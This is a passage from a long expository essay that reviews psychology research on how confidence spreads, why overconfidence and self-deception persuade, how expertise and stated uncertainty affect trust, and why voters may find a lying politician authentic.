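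Anderson and colleagues measured overconfidence as the part of a person's self-rating that their performance doesn't predict, so they were roughly comparing people of equal ability who rate themselves differently. These results therefore don't mean that the least able members end up in charge. If a group ranked its members purely by how good they think they are, someone at the 30th percentile who believes he is at the 60th would outrank an accurate colleague at the 50th, but not one at the 80th.

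Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found that groups still gave overconfident members higher status after receiving clear information about how well those members had really performed. This seems to contradict the calibration hypothesis, but both can hold if groups respond largely to manner, since Tenney and colleagues found that confidence backfired when people put it in words but mostly kept its benefit when they showed it through posture and voice. Status is also a broader judgement than credibility, so people may still respect a colleague and let him run meetings while privately doubting the figures he quotes.

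### Catching confidence from other people

A confident member may also make the others more or less confident in themselves, and psychologists have had reasons to expect either effect. Research on dominance has found that assertive behaviour often makes other people more submissive, which reduces conflict over who leads. If confidence works like this, one overconfident member will make the rest more modest. But people also copy the habits and attitudes of those around them. If they copy confidence, the whole group will become surer of itself, leaving fewer members who might urge caution.

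Cheng, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, tested these possibilities in six studies of overplacement. In the first, 104 students guessed strangers' personalities from photographs and estimated how their accuracy ranked among students at their university. They then worked in random pairs for 15 minutes, judging new photographs together. Afterwards, each student estimated again how well they had done when working alone. The correlation between partners' overplacement was −0.12 before they worked together, which could easily be chance, and 0.32 afterwards.

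The partners' influence on each other was fairly weak, though. For every 10 points of initial overplacement by a student's partner, the student's later overplacement was about 1.5 points higher, and the true figure could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 3 points. The partners had also shared a conversation, which may have affected them both.

In the other studies, participants did not talk with their partners. In the second, 425 people guessed weights from photographs after seeing two example answers from a fictional earlier participant. This partner had ranked at about the 25th percentile, and everyone with a partner saw her true rank. Some people learned that she had placed herself near the 90th percentile, and others that she had placed herself realistically, near the 27th. They then made two guesses and estimated how each one ranked. The people whose guesses and estimated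 ranks were most accurate entered a draw for $30, so boasting could only hurt their chances.

The table shows how many percentile points too high people placed themselves in this study and three of the later ones. Negative numbers mean they placed themselves too low.

| | Overconfident partner | Realistic partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after seeing the partner's answers | 15.1 | −10.8 | 26.0 |
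| After seeing the answers of someone who had seen the partner's | 8.9 | 0.1 | 8.8 |
| About three days later, guessing weights | 14.6 | 2.0 | 12.6 |
| About three days later, finding words | −6.2 | −15.3 | 9.1 |
| Partner from one's own university | 13.9 | −5.7 | 19.5 |
| Partner from a rival university | 2.1 | −1.4 | 3.5 |

In the second study, people who saw no partner placed themselves only 2 points too low on average. Compared with this group, seeing the overconfident partner raised people's placements by about 17 points, and seeing the realistic one lowered them by about 9.

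The study in the second row tested whether confidence passes to third parties. In it, 255 new people saw the real answers of people from the second study. These newcomers never saw the invented partner, but her opinion of herself still affected their opinions of themselves.

The effect shrank quickly along the chain. The two versions of the invented partner differed by 63 points in how highly they placed themselves, the people who saw them differed by 26, and the people who saw those people differed by 9. If each further person passed on a third of the difference, the next would differ by 3 points and the one after by 1, so the effect would soon disappear. But if ten people in a group all watch the same leader, each is only one step away from him. Status could therefore make confidence spread further, since members of a group tend to watch those with high status.

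### What people catch, and from whom

Participants in the second study knew that their partner had ranked badly, yet they still placed themselves higher if she placed herself high. The fourth study helps explain why. Cheng and colleagues gave each of 248 people a partner who was either good or bad at guessing weights and who placed herself either high or low. People overplaced themselves by 17.6 points when their partner wrongly thought she was excellent and by 22.1 when she was right to think so, a difference that wasn't reliable. People whose partner placed herself low overplaced themselves by about 6.5 points, whether she was good or bad at the task. People seem to have copied their partner's confidence with little regard for whether it was justified.

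Participants rated the overconfident partner as less competent than the skilled ones and said that she had influenced them least. In the previous section, an exposed adviser lost credibility but kept some influence over people's guesses. Here, people who didn't particularly respect a partner's skill still took on her way of rating herself, apparently without noticing.

Anchoring, people's tendency to make estimates close to a number they have just seen, may explain part of the effect, since participants had read a 91 or a 26 on the same scale they were about to use. But it fits the last study poorly. In that study, 248 students at the University of Illinois saw the same kind of answers, attributed either to a fellow student or to a student at Ohio State, which the instructions called their "biggest rival in college football". Anchoring should have affected both groups, but only the fellow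 student's self-rating had a clear effect.

The size of group loyalty's effect is less certain. The two groups differed by 16 points, with a margin of error from 2 to 30. Students had also described in several sentences how they resembled or differed from the partner, which people don't normally do before listening to someone.

The effect lasted for days in the fifth study, in which half of the 404 participants came back an average of 71 hours later. Nobody reminded them how their partner had rated herself. Some of them may have remembered rating themselves highly the first time and done so again more for consistency than because of their partner's lasting influence. That can't fully explain the effect on the word game, which they hadn't played in the first session.

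The word game also shows why "overconfidence spreads" is a slightly misleading summary. Most people underestimated how well they had done. Those who had met the overconfident partner were less pessimistic, so their self-ratings were more accurate on average. Confidence spreads, but whether it makes people's self-ratings less accurate depends on how they rated themselves to begin with.

Cheng and colleagues suggest this process helps explain why some groups are much more confident than others. They contrast the energy company Enron, where a former employee recalled that staff "arrogantly thought they were smarter than everybody else", with the !Kung hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari, who play down the size of their kills. They also cite a study by Glaser, Langer and Weber (2005), in which people working in banking and trading were more overconfident about their knowledge of finance than students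 heading for the same jobs. Newcomers may pick up confidence from colleagues, but the result would fit equally well if banks promote their most confident recruits and lose the others, as the status account would predict.

These studies didn't test whether people also catch confidence in particular claims from each other. If they do, agreement within a group becomes harder to interpret. Suppose three colleagues all say they are certain of a claim, and each one's certainty, taken alone, favours it by 4 to 1. If they judged separately, their combined certainty favours the claim by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. If two of them only caught their certainty from the first, the combined figure is still 4 to 1.

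### Deceiving oneself to persuade others

People may gain status by seeming confident, but they could do that by pretending. It is less clear why they should believe their own exaggerations, which can lead them into bad decisions. In 1976 the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. Someone who sincerely believes he is brilliant has no lie to conceal, so he avoids the nervousness or strained voice that may give a bluffer away.

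This theory predicts that people become privately more confident when they stand to gain by persuading somebody, and that this private confidence makes them more persuasive. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested both predictions in *Deception and self-deception*.

Participants took an intelligence test. Some then learned that they could earn money by convincing other participants, acting as employers, that they had done well. A control group heard nothing about this. Before anyone met an employer, the researchers measured each person's private estimate of the chance that they had one of the two best scores in their group.

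Asking participants how confident they were would have invited boasting, so Schwardmann and van der Weele used a betting procedure. Participants stated the probability P at which they would be equally happy with a lottery that wins a prize with probability P and a bet that wins the prize if they are in the top two. In the standard version of this procedure, a computer then draws a random percentage. If it is higher than P, the participant plays a lottery with that chance of winning. Otherwise, she gets the bet on her own score. Suppose she thinks her chance of being in the top two is 60% but says 80%. If the computer draws 70%, she gets a bet that she thinks has a 60% chance of winning, when an honest answer would have given her a 70% chance. Understating her confidence can also lower her chance of winning, so she does best by saying what she believes.

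People who expected to persuade an employer were more confident than the control group, even when they could earn money for accuracy. The usual explanation of overconfidence, that it feels good or reduces anxiety, doesn't account for this difference because both groups had those motives. The motives may, however, explain why people in both groups thought well of themselves.

To test the second prediction, the researchers gave participants performance feedback that was only partly reliable, so that chance made some people more confident than others who had done equally well. The participants then met the employers face to face. In *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, an essay about the experiment, the two economists explain that employers bet on who had performed well, which gave them good reason to look for the truth. Participants who were more confident by chance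 were still more persuasive, through both their words and their manner.

This is good evidence for Trivers's mechanism. Everyone who met an employer had a reason to act confident, so if acting worked as well as believing, the feedback should have made little difference. But the experiment doesn't show how a sincere believer would fare against a practised bluffer, such as an experienced salesman. It also shows only that self-deception can serve this purpose now, not that it evolved to do so.

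### Overconfidence as a peacock's tail

Dawson and de Meza think Trivers's account is incomplete because, if self-deception is so common, listeners should have learned to ignore sincere confidence, which would make self-deception pointless. They propose that overconfidence signals ability, and that listeners can trust this signal to some extent because overconfidence has drawbacks. The University of Bath compares it to a peacock's tail, which is heavy and attracts predators, so only the healthiest birds can survive with a large one.

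Overconfidence leads to bad decisions, such as starting a business that is likely to fail. Able people make fewer or less damaging mistakes of this kind. They also gain more from a good reputation, because when it gets them a job or a promotion, they can do the work. So the benefits of high self-belief can outweigh the harm for an able person but not for a less able one.

An invented example shows when confidence is a reliable sign of ability. Suppose a reputation for ability is worth 10 to an able person and 6 to a less able one, and the harm from acting on an inflated self-image is 4 for the able person and 8 for the less able one. The able person gains 10 − 4 = 6 by being overconfident, while the less able one would lose 2. Only the able person will be overconfident, so listeners who take high confidence as a sign of ability will be right. If the harm to the less able person falls from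 8 to 5, he gains 1 by being overconfident too, and listeners can no longer use confidence to tell the two apart.

In the full theory, nearly everyone is somewhat overconfident and listeners allow for it. De Meza argues that people who don't exaggerate therefore get underestimated. If people typically add 20 percentile points to their self-rating, for example, listeners will subtract 20, and someone who correctly claims to be at the 60th percentile will be taken for someone at the 40th.

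Dawson and de Meza also use the theory to try to explain loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. They argue that it works together with overconfidence, even though one bias makes people timid and the other makes them bold. Someone may talk like a superb investor but be too afraid of losses to risk their savings. This caution protects them from the worst results of their overconfidence, and because other people seldom see it, it doesn't spoil the impression they make. It can't prevent all the harm overconfidence does them, however, because then the signal would be worthless.

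Dawson also uses the argument to explain why men tend to be more overconfident than women. He argues that women historically looked for qualities in a mate that are hard to observe directly, such as status and commitment, so men had more need to signal them. This explanation is much more speculative than the rest of his argument. If people copy confidence mainly from those they see as similar to themselves, as the Illinois students did, boys and girls could also learn different habits from the people around them.

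### Whether following the confident is a mistake

Trivers's theory holds that confidence depends partly on what a speaker hopes to gain, so following the more confident speaker is riskiest when speakers have different incentives. For example, two financial advisers might disagree about an investment. One has good grounds to be 60% sure, but the prospect of a commission raises his sincere belief to 75%. The other earns no commission and is 70% sure, with good reason. A client who follows the more confident adviser chooses the one with weaker grounds. If the second adviser also earned a commission and became 85% sure, the client would choose the better-supported advice but still overestimate how likely it was to be right.

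The client's preference for confident people is more reasonable in Dawson and de Meza's theory. Confident people are more able on average, so she does well to prefer them as long as she discounts what they claim. This holds only if the speaker's self-belief harms him, which may not be the case when he is giving advice. If the 66-year-old woman takes aspirin on her neighbour's word and has a serious bleed, the harm from his mistake falls on her.

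Some of the data on how well confidence tracks ability come from the experiments on transmission. When Cheng and colleagues' students guessed personalities, their estimated and actual ranks correlated at only 0.02 before they met their partners. For guessing weights, the figure was 0.07 in the last study. In the word game it was 0.37. If both measures roughly follow bell curves, the chance that the more confident of two people is also the better one is

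½ + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. This gives about 51% for personalities, 52% for weights and 62% for words. Following the surer person would be almost useless on the first two tasks and moderately helpful on the third, where people could probably tell more easily how they were doing.

The experiments also found that confidence can change for reasons unrelated to ability. Two example answers from a stranger moved it by 26 percentile points, and unreliable feedback moved it enough to sway employers who stood to gain from judging correctly. These results suggest that much overconfidence isn't "hardwired", the word Dawson and de Meza use for it. They could reply that a few minutes of guessing weights has none of the consequences that are supposed to keep confidence in line with ability, and that their theory concerns a person's general self-belief over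 years of real decisions.

The theory gives a listener reason to ask whether the speaker has risked anything on his own belief. If the neighbour takes aspirin every day himself, he runs the same risk of bleeding, so he is more likely to mean what he says. But he may have no better way than the listener of finding out whether the tablets are helping.

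## How expertise raises or lowers credibility

The pharmacist knows more about aspirin than the neighbour does, but the woman has to judge that knowledge from signs such as a licence, a job title or a record of giving good advice. Another sign is an expert manner, which usually means exact figures, technical words and careful hedging. None of these signs guarantees knowledge. A doctor who stopped reading journals in 1995 may still have a licence, and the neighbour could quickly learn a few technical words.

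Real expertise also covers only some questions. Worsnip gives the example of an epidemiologist, who knows how a virus spreads but has no special knowledge of how to weigh the risk of infection against disruption to children's education. Experts who claim authority outside their field commit what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls "epistemic trespassing", and Worsnip thinks this can make people resent and distrust them.

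A good track record can mislead people choosing an adviser, because doing a task well and explaining it well are different skills. The Brighter Side of News' *Experts don't always give better advice* describes research by Levari and colleagues, in which more than 1,100 people played a game of making words from a board of letters and then said which advisers they would prefer. The researchers concluded that people may overvalue advice from top performers, who gave more advice than others but not better advice.

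### When economists persuade no more than the public

Most people say they value expert opinion. In the first study in *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion* (Meyers, Turpin and colleagues, 2020), 55% of 204 Americans said they trusted professional economists on economic policy, and 67% said Congress should rely on them. But these answers didn't predict how much participants changed their minds when they learned what economists thought.

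On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated their agreement with two statements: that trade with China makes most Americans better off, and that a return to the gold standard would help the average American. They then saw how 100 other people had answered, and rated the statements again. Half the participants read that the 100 were economists and half that they were members of the public, but both groups saw the same answers, which came from a real panel of economists. On China, all 100 agreed or strongly agreed.

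People who heard that economists were unanimous about China moved only about 15% of the way towards the economists' average answer, and the economists' influence was not reliably greater than the public's. In the weight-guessing experiments, people moved 54% of the way towards an adviser who had always been wrong.

Meyers and colleagues suspected that participants thought they already understood the economy. People often have an "illusion of explanatory depth", meaning they think they know how something works, such as a toilet, until they try to explain it step by step. In the later studies, participants first wrote an explanation of some kind. The table shows how many points they then moved towards the 100 people's view.

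| Study and issue | What participants did first | Towards economists | Towards the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, China | Nothing | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 1, gold standard | Nothing | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 2, China | Explained how the trade works | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 3, China | Explained how the trade works | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 3, China | Explained how recycling works | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 4, five issues | Explained how the issue works | 0.30 | 0.14 |
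| 4, five issues | Explained how a helicopter flies | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 4, five issues | Gave reasons for their own view | 0.31 | 0.08 |

After writing explanations, people reliably gave economists more weight than the public. Explaining recycling or helicopters worked about as well as explaining trade, so Meyers and colleagues think the exercise produces a general feeling of ignorance. They had expected giving reasons for a view to make no difference, but it also worked, perhaps because people who try to justify an economic view end up trying to explain the economy. In a fifth study, people who only copied out a block of text changed their views no more for economists than for the public, so writing alone doesn't seem to be enough.

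Economists may also start with some advantage, since they moved people further than the public did in every row of the table. On the gold standard, the gap was 0.18 points without any exercise, about the same as in the fourth study, and a study of 204 people could easily miss a real difference of that size. Earlier research had found that few people had an opinion about the gold standard beforehand, while most had one about trade with China. Expertise may therefore have more influence when people haven't made up their minds.

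Participants also had some reason to listen to the public, because the invented public was unanimous. If 100 people judge independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, their complete agreement favours a claim by (0.55 ÷ 0.45)¹⁰⁰, or about 500 million to 1. Real people get many of their opinions from the same places, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that, but it is still evidence. Whether trade makes people "better off" also depends partly on values, on which economists have no special authority.

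### Doubt about a figure and doubt about oneself

Scientists, doctors and journalists often avoid mentioning uncertainty because they expect it to make people trust them less. Whether it does seems to depend on what they say they are uncertain about.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones. But they didn't think less of advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one result was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception: people disliked it when an adviser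 who seemed confident added "probably".

So the pharmacist might do better to state firmly how much low-dose aspirin changes the odds of a heart attack and of serious bleeding, and add that nobody can know in advance whether either will happen to a particular patient. Unlike "I'm not sure, but probably not," that answer expresses uncertainty about the patient's future without casting doubt on the pharmacist's competence.

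A good rating doesn't necessarily mean that people follow the advice. Gaertig and Simmons tested this in 12 studies with 17,615 participants in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (2023). In most of the studies, people predicted upcoming sports results, saw an adviser's prediction, and chose which of the two to submit for a cash bonus. Some saw only the adviser's best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

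In all but one study, people were at least slightly more likely to choose the adviser's prediction if it came with a range, though not every difference was statistically significant. This may be because a range helps people check their own guess. Someone who had predicted 70 points would see that this was far outside the likely results.

However, these studies don't show that a hedging expert is more credible than someone who claims to be certain. The adviser that gave no range still called the prediction a "best" guess, which implies that it could be wrong. The adviser was also usually a statistical model, and people may not expect certainty from a model.

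### Uncertain numbers in the news

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) covers facts about the past and present, which readers might expect experts to know. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. One version added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and another added that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

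These are the average ratings across the three topics, on scales from 1 to 7:

| | Figure alone | Figure with a range | Figure with a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Van der Bles and colleagues then combined the results of four experiments. Giving a numerical range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source (0.03). A verbal warning lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. In a further experiment on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw different versions of a real article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the rate seem less certain but didn't detectably lower trust in the figure, the statisticians or the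 journalist.

The verbal warning may do more damage because it leaves readers to imagine the size of the error. The range for unemployment shows that the estimate is probably within 5% of the truth, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" could mean an error of any size. But in the second experiment, neither halving nor doubling the range changed how uncertain the figure seemed, perhaps because few readers know how precise an unemployment estimate should be.

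Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The text said that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with a wide range of 10% to 34%. Including the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points out of 7 and had no reliable effect on trust in the people who produced it. The verbal warning lowered trust in the figure by 0.26 points and trust in its producers by 0.12. In a second study, British participants saw daily COVID-19 deaths either for the past week or as a forecast for the next one. They generally found the forecast less certain but not less trustworthy.

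Readers reasonably trust a number less once they learn that it may be wrong, and it is encouraging that they don't trust its source less too. But Kerr and colleagues never found that admitting uncertainty *increased* trust. They also cite another pandemic study in which people who saw a forecast of deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists generally than people who saw a single number. Being honest about uncertain numbers seems to reduce trust in experts only slightly, but it doesn't reliably increase it.

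### When doubt makes an expert look better

Some listeners take moderate confidence as a sign of expertise. If a listener knows that the weaker team often wins football matches, a forecaster who is 95% sure of a result may seem not to understand football. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who thought reflectively rated moderately confident forecasters as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when there were signs that the outcome was predictable.

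The same research found that people also notice whether a forecaster's confidence varies. Suppose one forecaster is 75% sure about each of four matches, and another is 55%, 60%, 80% and 95% sure. The second is slightly less confident on average (72.5%), but she seems able to tell which matches are easier to predict. The first might be unable to tell, even if perfectly calibrated.

Personal doubt can sometimes help an expert too. In a 2010 study by Uma Karmarkar and Zakary Tormala, people read a review that gave a restaurant four out of five. Tormala explains in a DailyGood interview that some reviewers were certain of their rating, while others said they weren't because they had been there only once. When the reviewer was an expert, people were willing to pay more for a meal if the reviewer was uncertain. Tormala calls this surprising, and it seems to conflict with Gaertig and Simmons's finding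 that being "not sure" hurts advisers.

The two results may be compatible, because the reason given for the food critic's doubt had nothing to do with his ability to judge food. If a listener doesn't know how competent a speaker is, "I'm not sure" is evidence that he isn't very competent. If she knows he is an expert, the same words are more likely to mean he is careful or the question is hard. Surprise may also matter, since people expect critics to be confident and may read more attentively when one isn't. In a talk, Rude (2023) similarly proposed that findings on uncertain experts might be consistent once researchers consider what people think the uncertainty is about.

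### Humble scientists

Intellectual humility means being aware that one's knowledge is limited and that one's beliefs may be wrong. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,034 participants that tested whether intellectual humility makes scientists more credible.

In one experiment, people read an article about a scientist working on treatments for long COVID. In the humble version, a colleague said she was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". In the arrogant version, the colleague said she was "not afraid to assert what she knows". A neutral version did not describe her character. Another experiment featured a psychologist who studied conversations between political opponents.

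| | Arrogant | Neutral | Humble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the COVID scientist | 5.62 | 6.17 | 6.43 |
| Trust in the psychologist | 5.33 | 5.98 | 6.46 |
| Belief in the COVID research | 4.45 | 5.00 | 4.85 |
| Belief in the psychology research | 4.17 | 4.36 | 4.54 |

Arrogance clearly reduced trust in both scientists. Humility clearly increased trust only in the psychologist, and it didn't make people believe either scientist's research more than the neutral article did. With a climate scientist, 36% of people asked for information about switching to a plant-rich diet after reading the humble article, compared with 21% after the arrogant one. There was no neutral version of that article, so some of the difference may come from arrogance putting people off rather than humility persuading them.

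Scientists can't usually arrange for a colleague to praise their humility in the press, so the last study tested ways they could show it themselves. In the study, 679 people read interviews in which a scientist discussed the benefits of a break from social media. The scientist either showed personal humility (for instance, by sharing credit or changing his mind), described the limits of his methods, described the limits of his results, or did none of these. Trust in the scientist was above 6 out of 7 in every version, with no reliable differences. Belief in the research was 5.39 in the neutral version and 5.32 with personal humility, but fell to 5.02 when he described the limits of his methods and 4.89 when he described the limits of his results.

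These readers may have responded sensibly, since weaknesses in research are a reason to believe it less. But all research has weaknesses, and a scientist who mentions them will find it harder to get a claim accepted than one who leaves them out, even if people trust both equally as individuals.

### Sounding like an expert on a bad line

An expert's credibility can depend on things that have nothing to do with knowledge. In *Good Sound, Good Research* (2018), Newman and Schwarz changed only the sound quality of scientists' recorded talks. According to USC Today, 97 people watched short clips of two conference talks, one on engineering and one on physics, and heard one with good sound and the other with poor sound. A second experiment used radio interviews with scientists. In both experiments, people thought less of the research and the researcher when the sound was poor. Norbert Schwarz told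 Scientific American that listeners found the same researcher less qualified and less convincing, and assumed the research was less important.

In three experiments with 593 participants, Bild and colleagues (2021) found that people also rated witnesses as less credible when the audio was poor, by 0.32 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.55 in another. Participants who heard the poor audio gave the evidence less weight in deciding guilt and remembered fewer of the key facts. Part of the effect could therefore come from listeners missing some of what a witness said, but that would be no reason to think the witness less honest.

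In a more recent experiment at Yale, described by Alabama Public Radio (2025), hundreds of people each heard one recording of somebody, for example, applying for a job or making an insurance claim. Listeners thought less of speakers whose recordings the researchers had made tinny. An outside researcher told Scientific American that the effect might be different in real hiring, where applicants speak more spontaneously and employers have more at stake. Employers who meet several candidates will also have much more than a voice to judge them by.

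### Whether listeners are gullible

Mercier (2017) argues in *How Gullible Are We?* that listeners mostly aren't easy to fool, although the experiments on sound make them look that way. People depend on what others tell them, and Sperber, Clément and colleagues point out in *Epistemic Vigilance* that listeners need some protection against mistakes and lies for communication to remain worthwhile. Mercier reviews evidence that people check whether a claim fits what they already believe, whether its source is competent and well-meaning, and whether the arguments for it are good.

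Mercier has also looked for counterexamples. Harkness (2020) reports his conclusion that Nazi propaganda and Hitler's speeches failed to win over most people. *Book Review*, a review of Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday*, agrees that people are more discerning than their reputation suggests, but doubts that this makes successful deception rare.

The doubt seems fair, because checking a claim against their beliefs doesn't protect people when those beliefs are wrong or when they have none. Many American adults already share the neighbour's view of aspirin, so his advice will sound plausible to them. People guessing strangers' weights had little to check the advice against, and those who got no feedback followed a confident adviser almost completely. The same check can make people reject a claim that is surprising but true. Mercier's evidence therefore counts against the idea that confident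 speakers can make audiences believe anything, but it doesn't rule out that they can help familiar mistakes persist.

In *Due deference to denialism* (2017), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that many people reject established science because of how they filter what they hear, and that ignorance and poor reasoning explain little of it. Among American conservatives, those with more scientific knowledge and better reasoning skills are more likely to reject the consensus on climate change, possibly because they are better at finding objections to it.

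Levy does think that people overrate their own reasoning. When working alone, only about 10% of people solve the standard version of the card puzzle that Kruger and Dunning used, compared with about 70% when they can discuss it in groups. People greatly underestimate the benefit of discussion, even after solving the puzzle in a group. Someone who makes this mistake may think his own view of the climate is worth as much as the joint work of thousands of scientists. But if nearly everyone overrates individual reasoning, that tendency can't explain why conservatives and liberals reach different conclusions.

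According to Levy, liberals and conservatives both defer to others about climate change, but to different people. Listeners look for signs that a speaker is competent and means them well, and shared political values are one such sign. Once belief in climate change has become associated with the left, conservatives may think a scientist who affirms it is competent but doesn't mean them well. They then defer to think tanks or dissenting scientists who seem both competent and well-meaning. Liberals use the same method, but it leads them to the scientific consensus. Levy considers this luck, and thinks liberals could also end up deferring to the wrong people if they lost their trust in science.

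His best evidence comes from experiments that change a message's source but not its content. Israelis and Palestinians judged a peace proposal differently depending on which side had supposedly written it, and American liberals and conservatives responded similarly to welfare policies attributed to one or the other main party. When conservatives corrected false claims about Obamacare, the corrections worked on both liberals and conservatives.

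Later studies also fit Levy's account. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Trump supporters who learned that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden saw American scientists as slightly less informed and less impartial. Their trust in the journal itself fell considerably more. In *When research is me-search*, people who liked veganism trusted a researcher more after learning that the researcher had a personal stake in it, which they saw as a sign of commitment. People who didn't like veganism saw the same stake as bias and trusted the researcher less.

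The veganism study also suggests an objection. If people trust a researcher partly because they like what he stands for, they may be choosing whom to defer to in order to protect a conclusion they already want. Levy accepts that a claim's content has some influence, since responding to climate change probably means restricting markets, which many conservatives oppose. But he points out that American conservatives had a long tradition of protecting nature, and that the parties divided over the environment only fairly recently. He suggests that companies with an interest in delaying action may have deliberately turned climate science into a party issue, but says historians still need to test this.

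If Levy is right, making people feel more ignorant won't always bring them closer to the experts. The exercises Meyers and colleagues used made people listen more to economists, but someone who feels ignorant about the climate and doubts that scientists mean him well may instead rely more on the people he already trusts.

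## Why a speaker without evidence can seem more genuine

People call a speaker honest if what he says is accurate or if he says what he thinks. The neighbour who recommends aspirin is honest only in the sense that he means it.

Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2023), in *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts*, distinguish two ways people present themselves as honest. They can cite evidence that others can check (fact-speaking) or sincerely say what they feel or believe (belief-speaking). Suppose two councillors want a lower speed limit on the same road. One says, "Police recorded 14 injuries on this road last year, up from 9 the year before." The other says, "I feel sick every time I see a child cross that road, and I believe in my heart that it has to change." The first councillor is fact-speaking and the second is belief-speaking, but the first may have made up the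 figures and the second may be right about the danger.

*When Congress moves from evidence to intuition* gives the example of Donald Trump's claim that the crowds at his first inauguration were the largest ever. They weren't, but supporters who felt he believed the claim may have thought it honest. About 75% of Republican voters told pollsters he was honest, although he made more than 30,000 false or misleading claims in his first term. Some of these voters may have said so only to show support.

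Sincerity is evidence that a speaker isn't lying, but it doesn't show that he is right. Suppose the neighbour is right on 40% of yes-or-no medical questions and always says what he thinks. A doctor is right on 90% of them, but she says the opposite of what she believes one time in ten. Her statements are still true 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). She would have to misstate her beliefs more than 60% of the time before the neighbour became the better guide.

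### Why an obvious lie can seem authentic

Some voters admire a politician they know to be lying, which sincerity can't explain. In *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue* (American Sociological Review, 2018), Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan propose that such a politician can seem authentic without seeming sincere. *Perceiving politicians as true to themselves* notes that most of researchers' definitions of authenticity involve being true to oneself. Hahl and colleagues consider someone authentic if he is what he claims to be, and a politician may claim above all to be on his voters' side.

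"The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue" distinguishes two kinds of lie. A special-access lie is about something the speaker knows and the public doesn't, such as Bill Clinton's denial of his affair with Monica Lewinsky. The speaker hopes nobody will find out, so he still treats the truth as important. A common-knowledge lie is about something anyone can check, such as the size of a crowd. In the clearest cases, everybody knows the statement is false and that the speaker knows it too, so he is openly breaking the rule against lying.

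Voters who think the people enforcing this rule are corrupt or biased may like him for breaking it. The establishment will shun him, which makes it harder for him to abandon his voters and join it. His loyalty is credible because he has lost something by showing it, much as, in Dawson and de Meza's theory, overconfidence is a credible sign of ability because it does harm.

Hahl and colleagues expect this to happen only when voters feel that the political system is illegitimate. Outsiders may feel that way because the establishment seems to serve itself or a favoured group, and people who used to be favoured may do so because it now seems to prefer newcomers.

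Two online experiments, with 424 and 400 participants, tested the theory. Each participant ranked paintings by Klee and Kandinsky and was then assigned one of two "personality types", supposedly based on the ranking but actually at random. Participants next read about a student election at a college where the two candidates, one of each type, disagreed about banning alcohol on campus.

In a debate, the candidate who favoured the ban cited research linking alcohol on campus to sexual assault. His opponent replied that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. This was true in the version some participants read. Others had read that a journal had published the research, so they knew the reply was false. In their version, the opponent also accused the researchers of having a "radical feminist agenda" and made a sexist remark about girls and alcohol.

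Some participants also read about an event that gave the opponent's supporters a grievance. In the first experiment, the rival candidate, the sitting student president, had ignored a student's request for help with financial aid. In the second, a new dean had sided with the ban's supporters against the college's traditions.

The table shows how authentic the ban's opponent seemed to participants of his own type, on a scale from 1 to 7.

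| | When he lied and made the sexist remark | When he did neither |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with a grievance | 5.61 | 3.68 |
| Experiment 1, without one | 3.46 | 4.46 |
| Experiment 2, with a grievance | 5.22 | 4.71 |
| Experiment 2, without one | 3.68 | 4.72 |

Lying made the candidate seem more authentic only to people who shared his type and had a grievance. Without a grievance, even people of his own type found him less authentic when he lied.

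The effect was much larger in the first experiment (1.93 points) than in the second (0.51). The story in the first experiment made the rival candidate look selfish, so participants may have been reacting to him as well as to an unfair system. In the second story, the college authorities were at fault, so the second experiment is a better test of the theory.

The table also overstates the effect of the lie alone, because the lying candidate always made the sexist remark too. Hahl and colleagues tested the lie and the remark separately in the first experiment. Each made the candidate seem more authentic to people with a grievance, but the two together had a larger effect.

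In the first experiment, these people still rated the lying candidate as slightly less considerate than the truthful one (3.07 against 3.36). Hahl and colleagues call the lying candidate an "authentic jerk".

### Loyalty and agreement

A simpler possible explanation is that people call a candidate authentic out of loyalty to their group. The student elections suggest that loyalty isn't the whole explanation, because participants without a grievance marked their own candidate down for lying. But those participants had belonged to their group for only a few minutes, and someone who has voted for the same party for thirty years may defend its leader even without a grievance.

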